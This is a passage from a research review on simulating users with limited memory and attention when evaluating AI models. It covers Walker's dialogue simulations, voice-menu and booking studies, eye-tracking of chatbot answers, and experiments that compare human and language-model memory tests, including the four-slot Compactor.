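| Standard, costly search | Value of the piece | 1 | No clear effect (0.27) | Helped (86.43) | No clear effect (2.07) |
| Standard | Value of the piece | 10 | Harmed (7.69) | No clear effect (0.12) | Harmed (39.65) |
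| Shared reasons | Value of the piece | 0 | Helped (260.6) | Helped (195.5) | Helped (4.48) |
| Shared reasons | Value of the piece | 10 | Helped (246.4) | Helped (242.7) | Harmed (7.56) |
| Standard | Piece no longer available | 0 | Harmed (8.70) | No clear effect (0.44) | Helped (171.71) |
| No mistakes | Piece no longer available | 0 | No clear effect (3.64) | Helped (26.62) | Helped (267.72) |
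| Pairs in one room | Piece already placed | 0 | Helped (4.47) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Pairs across rooms | Piece already placed | 0 | Helped (21.94) | Helped (7.71) | Helped (38.85) |
| Pairs across rooms | Piece already placed | 10 | Helped (19.10) | Helped (3.94) | Helped (10.46) |

Walker had predicted that repetition would always benefit the agents with the least memory, but it did not help them in the standard task, and the closing remarks made them perform worse. Needing to agree on a reason or a conclusion mattered more than poor memory alone. In the pairs task, repetition helped even the agents with high memory when the pieces were in different rooms. These agents could see several possible pairs, so each partner might notice a different one. By mentioning the purple couch, the speaker showed the partner which pair it had in mind.

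The fifth row shows how testing with a near-perfect memory can mislead a developer. Reminders helped agents with low or middle memory a great deal but made high-memory agents do worse, so a developer who tested only with high-memory agents would remove them. In the sixth row, the same developer would add closing remarks that harm agents with low memory. Simulated users that remember too much can therefore fail Bernard and Balog's condition that they rank assistants as real users do. Lin and Tomlin emphasise that testing with perfect recall rewards assistants for saying too much, but it can also reward them for saying too little.

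The benefit in the sixth row, however, arises because nothing in this memory ever disappears, so an agent that has used the rug still has old records of owning it. A narrow search mostly finds the recent record that the rug is gone, while a wide search finds more of the old ones, and the agent may conclude that it still has the rug. Walker was unsure whether people make this mistake for the same reason, but described believing there were eggs in the refrigerator after using them in a quiche the evening before. The result reflects this way of settling conflicting beliefs more than it reflects perfect recall in general. A language model that reads a transcript in order may handle an update quite differently.

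The evidence on the no-mistakes task is less clear for agents with low memory. Walker's closing summary lists them among those that benefited, but the test statistic of 3.64 falls just short of significance. In the earlier experiments, which penalized messages, inferences and searches, Walker found a benefit at radii of 3 to 6. Those experiments also show how much the choice of fact matters. In the shared-reasons task, closing remarks about the rug did harm at radii of 1 and 3 because they pushed out the values that the agents needed to agree on. Walker (1993) concludes in *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue* that repetition is most useful when it meets a specific need of the situation.

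More memory did not always improve performance either. Agents with larger memories made better plans when searches carried no penalty. But when Walker deducted only 0.001 points for each search step, agents with high memory performed about as well as those in the middle group.

### From simulated partners to people

No people took part in these experiments, and the results cannot predict how people would score, in large part because they depend on the point deductions chosen for the simulation. Raising the deduction for a message from 0 to 10 points makes a harmless reminder harmful in the standard task, and Walker writes that it makes no sense to fix absolute deductions to match human processing. The large test statistics show that the program behaves consistently, not that people behave like it. Leong and colleagues later measured the effect of repetition on human listeners.

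The simulations show that the best way of speaking can depend on the listener's memory even when the task and the available facts stay the same. Walker argued that this should carry over to other tasks, because the strategies came from real conversations and most joint planning involves proposals and reasons. That is plausible for the general pattern, but much less so for the exact radius at which a reminder starts to help.

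A more serious gap for today's assistants is that both partners in Walker's main experiments had the same memory limit, whereas a person forgets parts of a conversation that an assistant records almost completely. Walker's pilot studies suggested that partners with unequal memory need different strategies. When agents told each other all their options before furnishing a room, equally limited partners did not benefit, because the list pushed other useful facts out of memory. But when one partner had no limit, it could help for the limited agent to pass on important facts before forgetting them.

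The agents also followed fixed strategies, giving a reminder with every proposal or with none. Walker and Rambow argued that a good speaker needs a model of what the listener currently has in mind, so that it can leave out reminders of facts the listener can still easily recall. They suggested that speakers might use their own attention as that model. *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving* (Jordan and Walker, 1996) tested the idea in simulation, with agents that gave a reminder only when it would reduce the total effort, and the results supported it. Using one's own attention as the model relies on the two partners having similar memories. An assistant that judged a person's memory by its own context window would assume that the person still had everything in mind, and would never give a reminder.

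## What people notice and keep from an assistant's answers

When researchers tested telephone menus on people, callers forgot just as much with short menus as with long ones, and made more mistakes with the short ones. One widespread guideline had limited menus to three options and another to five, often with a reference to Miller's paper on the number seven. The reasoning was that callers have to remember the options to compare them.

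### Voice menus

In *Working Memory Failure in Phone-Based Interaction*, Huguenard and Lerch (1993) started with PBI USER, a program that simulates a caller using phone menus. It has a fixed supply of "activation", which it needs both to keep facts in memory and to process them. If a menu option takes so much processing that the supply runs short, the program reduces the activation of everything at once. Processing then slows down, and some facts become too weak to use. Because the load rises and falls again with each option, Huguenard and Lerch predicted that the number of options in a menu would not affect forgetting.

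They tested the prediction on 87 students, who used a simulated telephone system to register for courses. One version of the system had four levels of menus with three options each, and the other had two levels with nine options each. Both led to the same 81 functions. A task such as "add class 123" appeared briefly on a screen, and students could ask once to see a forgotten detail again. With either version, students failed about 10% of the tasks and asked for a reminder on about 13% of those they completed.

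The short menus did lead to more wrong turns, in 24% of completed errands compared with 13%. Huguenard and Lerch had expected this because three broad headings are vaguer than nine specific ones. But the number of choices could explain the difference by itself. If each choice goes wrong with probability e, the chance of at least one wrong turn in m choices is

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

With e at 6.5%, this gives 24% for four choices and 13% for two, which matches the results. The short menus may simply have required twice as many decisions.

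Memory strongly affected whether students completed their errands. They failed 4% of errands given one at a time and 13% of those given in pairs. Students with the lowest working-memory scores failed more than twice as often as those with the highest. The simulated customer in τ-bench cannot fail this way, because its instructions stay in its context window for the whole conversation. A realistic simulated user would sometimes forget part of what it wanted, as well as what the assistant had told it.

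Commarford, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *A comparison of broad versus deep auditory menu structures*, found a similar advantage for long menus when people spoke to an e-mail system. People with low working-memory capacity benefited most from the longer menus, although the guideline for short menus was meant to protect memory.

### Remembering an appointment

Wolters, Georgila and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems*, tested whether offering fewer options at a time and confirming each choice made a conversation easier to remember. They analysed results from 24 younger adults (average age 22) and 24 older adults (average age 65). Each person booked nine healthcare appointments using nine versions of a voice system, with a hidden experimenter interpreting their speech in place of the system. The versions offered one, two or four options at a time,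 and confirmed each choice with a separate question, by mentioning it in the next question, or not at all.

After each booking, participants spent about five minutes on a questionnaire. Then they tried to recall who they were seeing, on what day, at what time and where, for up to seven points.

| Options at a time | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Median turns, younger | Median turns, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
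| 1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 12 |

Neither offering fewer options nor confirming choices improved recall, even for the quarter of participants with the lowest working-memory scores. Confirming each choice with a separate question also raised the median conversation length from 9 turns to 17 for younger people and from 12.5 to 22 for older people.

However, this task put little strain on memory. Participants had a written schedule in front of them and only needed to notice which of the offered times was free. Every version ended by reading out all four details, so even people who had received no confirmations heard a summary. Participants also knew a memory question was coming. Average scores were around 90% of the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The experiment is good evidence against adding confirmations to a short booking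 call, but much weaker evidence about a long conversation in which nobody repeats the important points at the end.

Wolters and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Huguenard and others, in which shorter menus helped callers at first but made the conversation longer, so callers forgot what they had heard earlier and the benefit was cancelled out. A simulator that limits only how much a user can take from one message would not reproduce this forgetting. It would reward an assistant for splitting everything into small pieces, however long the conversation became.

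### Choosing what to read aloud

An assistant can also reduce the load by leaving out what the user doesn't need. *A Strategy for Information Presentation in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Demberg, Winterboer and Moore, 2011) compares two ways of describing flights. One groups the available flights by shared features and lets the caller narrow them down. The other uses the caller's known preferences to pick out suitable flights, explains the trade-offs (for example, that the only flight on a favourite airline requires a connection), and then briefly mentions the rest.

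In the first experiment, 38 people read transcripts of both systems and preferred the tailored one in 63% of comparisons. In the second, a different group of 40 people heard the same dialogues and preferred it in 55%, which was no longer statistically significant. The tailored system's turns were longer, which may matter more to listeners than to readers, who can go back. But the difference between 63% and 55% could also be due to chance or to the different groups of people.

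A related experiment provided stronger evidence that the turns were too long. When people used the two systems while driving in a simulator, the tailored system in some cases increased their mental load and affected their driving. Demberg and colleagues therefore limited each turn to four sentences and generally gave full details of no more than two flights. They also left out anything the caller could work out, such as the travel time when the system had already given the departure and arrival times.

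They then asked 34 people to play a business traveller and book four flights each, two with each system. This time, turns were about equally long in both systems. People booked the best flight in 62 of 68 bookings (91%) with the tailored system, compared with 50 of 68 (74%) with the other. They also needed fewer turns per booking, 10.5 instead of 14.5. A penalty on long messages would have given the two systems nearly the same score on each turn, even though people made much better decisions with the tailored one.

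This experiment measured choices, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from memory. A caller who booked a worse flight may have forgotten the best one or never heard of it. In the reading and listening experiments, people felt that the tailored system gave them a better overview of the available flights, but with the shorter turns this difference was no longer significant.

### Reading a chatbot's answer

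Someone listening to a list has to keep the early items in mind while the later ones arrive. Wolters and colleagues point out that a listener who wants to check an item usually has to ask the system to play that part again. Readers can look back, so a long written list need not burden their memory, but they may never look at the line that matters.

Eye-tracking shows that people read selectively even when answers are short. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they read and rated chatbot answers averaging 58 words. On average, participants never looked directly at about half of the words. They didn't necessarily miss half of the content, because readers can take in many short or predictable words without looking straight at them. These participants also had good reason to read carefully, because they had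 to choose the better of two answers, and all had at least a master's degree.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations outside the laboratory, using webcams to estimate where 59 paid online workers were looking while they asked chatbots about topics they had chosen. On average, the workers paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. They quickly reached the end of short answers and looked back over them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones.

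Readers varied widely around the average. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. Ordinary users probably skip more than these workers did, because Chang and colleagues had removed 24 of the original 83 after checking how much of the text they had viewed and how well they summarised it. They also required everyone to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation.

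People can like long answers without reading them in full. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants often said they scanned the longer answers for relevant information, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the detail. Only one participant in ten directly answered an assistant's clarifying questions, although nearly everyone had done so in an earlier study with different assistants. In the longest answers, these questions sometimes appeared in the middle, where someone scanning could easily miss them. This is a problem for developers who use a simulated user's rating as the reward, because a simulated user with realistic tastes might give high marks to an answer it had only skimmed.

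### Length and understanding

Records of real conversations give mixed results on reply length. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied 1,718 moments when students using a chatbot for programming help in a university course seemed confused. They looked at what the student wrote after the chatbot's next reply. Longer replies were followed by more confusion and fewer signs of understanding, such as "I see" or a correct use of the idea. Replies with an example or comparison were followed by more signs of understanding.

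These are correlations, and harder questions may have received longer answers. A language model did the labelling, and "I see" is weak evidence that a student has understood, let alone that the student will remember. Even so, the result on examples is a reason not to reward brevity alone, because adding an example usually makes a reply longer.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* found no fixed relationship between length and difficulty in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health. It measured difficulty by how often people repeated a request or asked for clarification. People repeated requests less often when short answers used a more varied vocabulary, but this association faded as answers grew longer. A simulator with a fixed word limit would miss this interaction between length and vocabulary.

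Both measures also leave out people who don't realise they missed something, such as the customer who skims past the restocking fee. To find this failure, a researcher has to question people afterwards, as Wolters and colleagues did. None of these studies of written answers tested memory this way, so they are better evidence of what people look at than of what they retain. Leong and colleagues' experiment with 201 listeners measures memory more directly, but for speech.

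People may also remember less when an AI does the writing for them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* cites an experiment by Chen and others in which highly automated note-taking reduced people's effort but also how much they understood and remembered later. Partial help could keep them more engaged. A simulated user that treats an assistant's notes as its own knowledge would therefore remember too much.

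### Age, expertise and fatigue

Age is a poor predictor of what a person will remember. The older participants in Wolters and colleagues' experiment were much slower than the younger ones on a symbol-matching test, scoring 52 against 75, but they knew more words and remembered almost as much about their appointments. Speed on the matching test correlated with recall at 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for working memory was 0.18 and not statistically significant. But with only 48 people, that result doesn't rule out an effect of working memory, and the two correlations are too close to show that speed matters more.

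Wolters and colleagues also cite a telephone-menu study by Sharit and others, in which hearing, working memory and selective attention predicted performance. Once the researchers accounted for these abilities, age made no further difference. A persona prompt that gives a language model an age of 75 does not set any of these abilities. The older volunteers were unusually healthy and well educated, and the analysis excluded two people, aged 75 and 81, who could not complete the working-memory test, so people with the greatest difficulties are largely missing from this evidence.

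Expertise changes how much information is useful. Research on teaching has found an "expertise-reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners becomes unnecessary or even harmful for people who know the subject. Demberg and colleagues cite a study that found something similar for recommendations. People who didn't know the options well appreciated longer, tailored summaries more than people who already knew what they wanted.

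These experiments provide almost no evidence about fatigue. Wolters and colleagues' participants booked nine appointments in a row and may well have tired, but each used the nine systems in a different random order. This made the comparison between systems fair but averaged out any effect of tiredness. Measuring fatigue would require comparing recall early and late in a long session.

### Simulating a reader who skips

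Recent memory-limited simulators usually show the language model all of the text and then restrict what it can keep. Simulating attention requires an earlier step to select which parts the user notices. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated schoolchildren lack this step and that they did not model drifting attention or fatigue.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested a language model that other researchers had trained to predict readers' eye movements, using recordings of people reading 800 sentences. For each word, the model predicts how long readers will look at it and what share of them will look at it at all. A simulator could use that share to decide which words a simulated user sees.

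The predictions only partly matched how people read. Real readers spent longer per word on answers marked as worse in the original dataset, and looked at the words more often. The program predicted a difference in reading time little more than half as large, and did not reproduce the difference in the number of looks. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues considered only the answers on which participants agreed, the predictions showed no significant differences, but the human recordings still did. Training on separate sentences also gives a program no examples of someone abandoning a long answer halfway through.

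A language model's attention weights are not a ready substitute for measurements of human attention. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared these weights with the time people spent on each word and found some correlation, but it was weaker in newer versions of Meta's Llama model than in older ones. Better language models may therefore be worse guides to where people look.

A developer could instead begin with a simple stopping rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose that after each sentence a reader goes on to the next with probability p. The chance of reaching sentence n is then

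pⁿ⁻¹

If readers have a 90% chance of continuing after each sentence, only 39% reach the tenth sentence and 14% reach the twentieth. An assistant that mentions a restocking fee in the tenth sentence can reach everyone by moving it to the first. Repeating it in the twentieth reaches only people who have already read it. Training with a simulated user that skims would therefore teach an assistant to put important facts first, while training with one that forgets could teach it to repeat them.

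The rule would still need data from real readers. If 39% of users read everything and the rest read only the first sentence, the same share would reach the tenth sentence as before, but only 39% would reach the second, instead of 90%. Chang and colleagues' recordings suggest that real users are a mixture of such types. A developer could represent fatigue by lowering p as the conversation continues, but none of these human studies shows how quickly p should fall.

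Simulating patience is a separate problem, because a user may read everything and still give up. Google Research found that its simulated shoppers were unreasonably patient. In *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin suggest giving simulated users different aims, such as finishing with as little effort as possible. They also propose training assistants with simulated users that have limited "attention spans" to see whether the assistants communicate more efficiently, but they report no such experiment.

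Wolters and colleagues used their recordings to build simulated older and younger callers. Some of the older people named the person, day and time they wanted in their first sentence, while others waited for the system to ask. Simulated callers built from such recordings can reproduce how people talk, but the recordings do not show what a caller failed to notice. A developer also needs data like the recall scores that Wolters and colleagues collected after each call to simulate that.

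## Memory tests given to people and to language models

To build a simulated user that forgets as people do, developers need to know how much people forget and how to get a language model to forget the same things. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published ten memory tests that they had given to people and language models. Most models remembered nearly everything, and telling them to act like forgetful people changed little. Restricting them to four notes brought their scores much closer to people's, but the models still made different mistakes than people did.

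### The ten tests

Four of the tests use short lists. In the digit-span test, digits appear one at a time and the participant types them back in order. The lists get longer, with two at each length, and the score is the longest length at which the participant gets both right. Another test works the same way, but the participant types the digits in reverse. In the N-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the participant judges whether each matches the letter one, two or three places earlier. In the word-recognition test, the participant judges whether each word is new or has already appeared. The test ends at the third mistake.

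Three tests require people to remember how facts are connected. One presents sentences such as "Alice lives in New York", and some later sentences report that a person has moved. After every two sentences, participants name the city where someone lives now. In the map test, participants have a minute to learn which places have roads between them, and then choose workable routes from memory. In the crafting test, they have a minute to learn which items combine to make other items, as in the video game Minecraft.

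The other three tests use longer texts. In two of them, participants have three minutes to read about 600 words before the text disappears, and then answer ten multiple-choice questions. One text is a factual passage based on Wikipedia, and the other is a story with questions mostly about the order of events. In the last test, participants read a story for five minutes and then type out as much of it as they can. A program scores the retelling on its similarity to the original, with a maximum score of 1.

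Wang and colleagues recruited 50 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person took the tests in random order in a single session of up to an hour, and 40 finished all ten. The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, two of Meta's Llama models and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table compares people's average scores with those of GPT-5.4 and the small Llama 3 8B when the models received only a description of the test.

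| Test | Top score | People | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 20 | 6.88 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits in reverse | 20 | 5.90 | 20 | 9.08 |
| N-back | 100% | 86.6% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Word recognition | 100 | 34.5 | 100 | 42.1 |
| Where people live now | 10 | 6.79 | 8.84 | 10 |
| Map | 15 | 10.98 | 15 | 12.88 |
| Crafting | 15 | 12.57 | 15 | 10.58 |
| Order of events in a story | 10 | 7.96 | 9.80 | 9.22 |
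| Facts from a passage | 10 | 7.08 | 10 | 10 |
| Retelling a story | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.4 did better than people on every test. Llama 3 8B did worse than people on the N-back and crafting tests, but a low score doesn't always mean poor memory. Guessing would give 50% on the N-back test, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5% and one version of Qwen3 scored zero. These models probably misinterpreted the instructions or answered in the wrong format.

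People may also have lost points for reasons other than forgetting. Reading the 600-word passage in three minutes requires 200 words a minute, so slower readers may not have finished it. Some participants may have raised their scores by writing things down at home. None of the tests is a conversation, in which people can ask for a reminder and have their own reasons to care about particular facts.

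### A score for similarity to people

Wang and colleagues wanted simulated participants to match people's score distribution, meaning how scores are spread over the group, as well as the average. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance. With two groups of equal size, a researcher can calculate it by ranking the scores in each group from lowest to highest, pairing them off and averaging the differences. In general, the distance is

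W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of people who score t or less, and G(t) is the same share for the model's runs. Wang and colleagues divided the distance by the range of possible scores and subtracted the result from 1. They call this measure "humanlikeness", and a value of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

For the digit-span test, every model recalled 20 digits when it received only a description of the task. People averaged 6.88 and none went above 20, so the distance is simply the difference between the averages:

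20 − 6.88 = 13.12

13.12 / 20 ≈ 0.66

1 − 0.66 = 0.34

The published figure is slightly lower, at 0.324, which would correspond to a human average of about 6.5 digits.

Two groups can have the same average even when their individual results differ. Suppose three people recall five, seven and nine digits, while a simulator recalls seven every time. The differences are two, zero and two, which average 1.33, and the score is 1 − 1.33/20, or 0.93. The simulator has the right average but doesn't represent the person who recalls five digits or the one who recalls nine.

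A simulated user that cannot recall a single digit scores about 0.66, because it is about 6.9 digits away from the average person. That is almost double the score for perfect recall, although someone who cannot repeat one digit is hardly a typical user. The score also depends on where the test ends. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), the models tested could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly. If Wang and colleagues' test had gone up to 50 digits and their models had recalled them all, the score for perfect recall would have dropped from 0.34 to 0.14, with no change in the memory of either the people or the models.

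### Telling a model to forget

Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The task prompt only described the test. In the human prompt, they told the model that it was "simulating a human participant in a psychology experiment" and described what a person would experience, including time limits and disappearing text. In the memory prompt, they also told the model to behave as realistically as possible and to remember that "humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes".

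The human prompt raised no model's average score over the ten tests by more than 0.035. The memory prompt raised the average by 0.133 for one version of Qwen3-30B, a "thinking" model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and by less than 0.08 for the other eight models. With the memory prompt, the digit span of that Qwen model fell from 20 to 4.3, well below the human average, but five of the nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still recalled all 20 digits.

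On some tests, instructions to act like a person made models perform less like people. When GPT-5.4 had to keep track of where people lived, its average rose from 8.84 with the task prompt to 9.96 with the human prompt and 10 with the memory prompt, while human participants averaged 6.79. Its similarity score fell by 0.13. Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 6.56 with the task prompt, very close to the human average, but 10 with the human prompt. The human prompt describes this test in more detail, for instance by explaining that each sentence disappears before the next one, and this may have raised the models' scores more than the instruction to act like a person lowered them.

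Story retelling was the exception. With the task prompt, most of the models reproduced the story almost word for word. With the memory prompt, similarity to the original story fell from 0.94 to 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.00 to 0.60, the human average, for the thinking version of Qwen3-8B. But Claude Opus 4.6 still reproduced the story almost perfectly. Many of the models could imitate an imperfect retelling, perhaps because language models have plenty of practice at writing loose summaries. To imitate forgetting a digit, by contrast, a model has to give a wrong answer while the right one is still in its context window.

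These results are a reason to doubt persona prompts that only describe a customer as forgetful. The instruction doesn't remove anything from the model's context window, so the model has to infer what a forgetful customer would no longer know. If it does this badly, or doesn't follow the instruction, the simulated user still remembers everything.

### Examples of human answers

A developer could also show the model how people answer. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 on the digit-span and word-recognition tests. They picked five participants at random and put their complete answers into the prompt, including their mistakes and where each test ended.

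GPT-5.4 performed more like people when it was shown examples from the same test than when it was given any of the three prompts. Examples from the other test made little or no difference, although both tests measure working memory. For instance, showing GPT-5.4 where people failed at recognising words did not help it fail realistically at recalling digits.

The model most likely copied details of the particular test, such as the length at which people start to fail, without learning anything general about forgetting. If so, a developer simulating customers who discuss a refund would need records of what customers forget in such conversations, and new records for medical advice. But the experiment used only one model and two tests, so it can't show how far examples would transfer between two more similar tasks.

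### Four notes in place of the text

Wang and colleagues' alternative was to take the original text away. They built a memory-limited simulator called the Compactor, which works as follows:

1. The software shows the model the test material and gives it an empty store with four slots. Each slot has a short label that the model chooses, such as "characters", and holds a note in the model's own words.
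2. The model can write a note, replace one or delete one. If all four slots are full, the software rejects any note with a new label.
3. When the model has finished, the software removes the original material.
4. The software calls the model again with only the four notes and the question, and the model answers from those.

The four-slot limit comes from Cowan's estimate of how many chunks people can hold in working memory. Wang and colleagues also told the model to put only one chunk in each slot and to count one to three list items as a chunk. The software enforced the number of slots but not the size of each note.

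The Compactor raised every model's average similarity score, by between 0.05 for Llama 3 8B and 0.26 for the thinking version of Qwen3-8B. Its largest effect on the digit-span test was an increase of 0.61, to about 0.93, for two models that recalled seven digits. The table gives the results for digits and for the two sets of reading questions.

| | Digits recalled | Facts, out of 10 | Order of events, out of 10 |
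|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.88 | 7.08 | 7.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10.00 | 9.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 9.54 | 8.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 7.56 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 4.92 | 5.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8.28 | 7.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 7 | 8.24 | 7.60 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19 | 8.66 | 7.74 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 9 | 8.74 | 7.26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9 | 8.18 | 7.48 |

Four slots of three digits hold at most twelve digits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and one version of Qwen3-30B recalled 19 or 20, so they must have put more in the slots than the instructions allowed. Developers may well want to build simulated users on the strongest models, but the two strongest models in the experiment exceeded the limit the most on the digit-span test. A cap on the length of each note would be harder to get around.

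With the same four slots, Llama 3 8B remembered too little on one test and too much on another. It recalled no digits but answered 7.56 factual questions correctly, slightly more than people did. Llama 3.3 70B was close to people on digits but much worse than people on both sets of questions. A developer who adjusts a simulator's memory using one kind of material therefore can't assume that it will be realistic for another.

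On the factual questions, the gain in similarity to people ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.29 for Llama 3 8B. On the questions about the order of events, most models became more like people, but both Llama models became slightly less so. The factual passages came from Wikipedia, which language models are typically trained on, so a model could answer some questions without any notes. Asking the models the same questions without showing them the passages would show how many they could answer from training alone.

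Some of the improvement in the averages did not come from forgetting. The version of Qwen3-30B that scored zero on the N-back test scored 84.8% with the Compactor, close to people's 86.6%. The Compactor had somehow corrected whatever was wrong with the model's answers, which raised its similarity score on that test by 0.83. Excluding the N-back test lowers the model's average gain from 0.23 over ten tests to about 0.16 over nine. Llama 3.3 70B also improved on the N-back test, and excluding it lowers that model's average gain from 0.21 to about 0.17.

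Notes can also improve a model's memory. Without the Compactor, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B kept track of the homes of only 4.56 people, fewer than human participants did, but with it the model reached 10. Four slots are enough for ten people if the model writes several names in each. The Compactor was meant to limit the model's memory, but here it worked as a notepad and made the model less like a person.

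The Compactor also captures little of how people differ. Its average digit span was a whole number for all nine models, which suggests that each model gave the same result every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design it to reproduce these differences, and suggest that persona prompts might add some variety. Without that variety, 50 simulated users might all have the same memory span, and an assistant that works for people with an average memory could pass the test even if it works for nobody with a poor memory.

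### Notes compared with a plain summary

The Compactor both shortens the material and divides it into slots, and shortening alone might explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore compared it with a simpler method, in which the model writes a single summary of about a paragraph and then answers from that. They ran the comparison on GPT-5.4 and the thinking version of Qwen3-8B, using the simpler method both with and without an instruction to act like a person. Averaged over the tests, the Compactor matched people better than the simpler method did, with or without the instruction.

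Shortening the text is therefore not enough. But the comparison doesn't establish that the four slots made the difference, because the instructions also differed. The model writing a summary was told to make sure it captured whatever the test would require. The Compactor's instructions told the model to "accept that the rest will be lost" and to be imperfect, as a real person would. A clearer test would change only the number of slots in the Compactor, or keep four slots and tell the model to save as much as it could.

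The Compactor is still a useful starting point. It removes the source, so an assistant can't rely on the simulated user having the exact words, and it works with an ordinary language model without further training. Wang and colleagues went on to use it to predict which biographies readers would remember best, and Leong and colleagues later ran it on 27 models with passages that people had listened to.

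### The same score with different mistakes

The digit-span score measures only how long a list a participant can repeat without a mistake, so two participants with the same score may make quite different mistakes on the next list. Wang and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that neither the memory prompt nor the Compactor reproduced the mistakes people make.

Models with the memory prompt often repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. In this example, only the fifth digit is wrong:

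6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9 → 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9

With the Compactor, models often repeated the beginning correctly and left out the rest:

3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1 → 3 1 0 3 4

People rarely made either kind of mistake. Their wrong answers had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the memory prompt.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how likely a digit was to be wrong when the one before it was wrong:

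| | Chance of an error after an error |
|---|---|
| People | 71.2% |
| Memory prompt | 56.1% |
| Compactor | 94.1% |

The two examples show where these differences come from. In the first, the digit after the mistake is correct, so this answer would give 0%. In the second, the last three digits are missing, so both digits that follow a missing one are also missing, giving 100%. People made mistakes in runs but often recovered. The runs may occur partly because leaving out one digit shifts all the later ones. Someone who hears 5 2 8 1 9 7 and types 5 2 1 9 7 has forgotten one digit, but every position from the third onwards is wrong.

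The Compactor's pattern probably comes from its instructions, which were to form chunks "starting from the beginning" and to save nothing once the slots were full. Different instructions could produce a simulated user that forgot the beginning and kept the end, and it might have the same digit span. Lin and Tomlin warned developers about such arbitrary decisions. An assistant trained with the current Compactor could learn to put everything important first, which is often good practice, but this training would not teach it to help a user who had mixed up two digits of a booking code.

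*Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?* used the same human data for a stricter test, in which the simulator had to produce the same wrong digit as a particular person. It compared the Compactor, running on Qwen3-Next-80B, with a simple statistical model trained on 473 human trials. In the remaining 119 trials, people typed a wrong digit or stopped early at 52 positions. The Compactor matched the person's answer at four of these positions, the statistical model at seven, and random guessing at three.

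With so few errors, the difference between seven and four could easily be due to chance. The statistical model also had an advantage, because it had learned from people taking the same test. The result for random digits is more informative, because it shows no sign that the Compactor could predict individual mistakes. But no simulator could predict them all, because the same person might make a different mistake on a second try. A fairer standard, which the comparison did not measure, would be how often one person's wrong answers match another's on the same list.

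A simulated user may not need to make exactly the same mistakes as a particular person. To decide whether an assistant should offer a long or a short list of options, it may be enough to know that people will forget some of the items. The kind of mistake matters much more in teaching, because a tutor has to respond differently to a pupil who stops halfway than to one who confuses two steps.

### Perfect recall in word prediction

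The ten tests measure what a model answers when someone asks it to take a test. Research on reading gives a different kind of evidence, because it uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, and the model doesn't have to play anyone. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability of the word given the text so far. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. People generally take longer to read words they don't expect, so a model that predicts words as people do should also predict how long people spend on them.

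Until about 2022, language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times, but Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship then reversed. Many words are much more predictable to the newer models than to people, so the models underestimate how long people take to read them. Oh and Linzen attribute this to both the models' knowledge and their memory of the preceding text.

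Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found that people's guesses for the next word closely matched the predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first time a passage appeared, but diverged when it repeated. The model had gained no knowledge of the world before the repeat, so the difference must come from how people and the model use what they have just read.

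The same problem affects predictions of reading times. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found that when people read a text a second time, the language model's surprisal was close to zero and did not predict how long they spent on each word.

Language models are also less prone to interference. People often miss the mistake in "The keys on the table is rusty" because the singular "table" stands next to the verb. Oh and Linzen report that Transformers make this kind of error much less often. Swapping two refund amounts is a larger error of the same kind, and replacing the text with four clear notes would not make a model more likely to make it.

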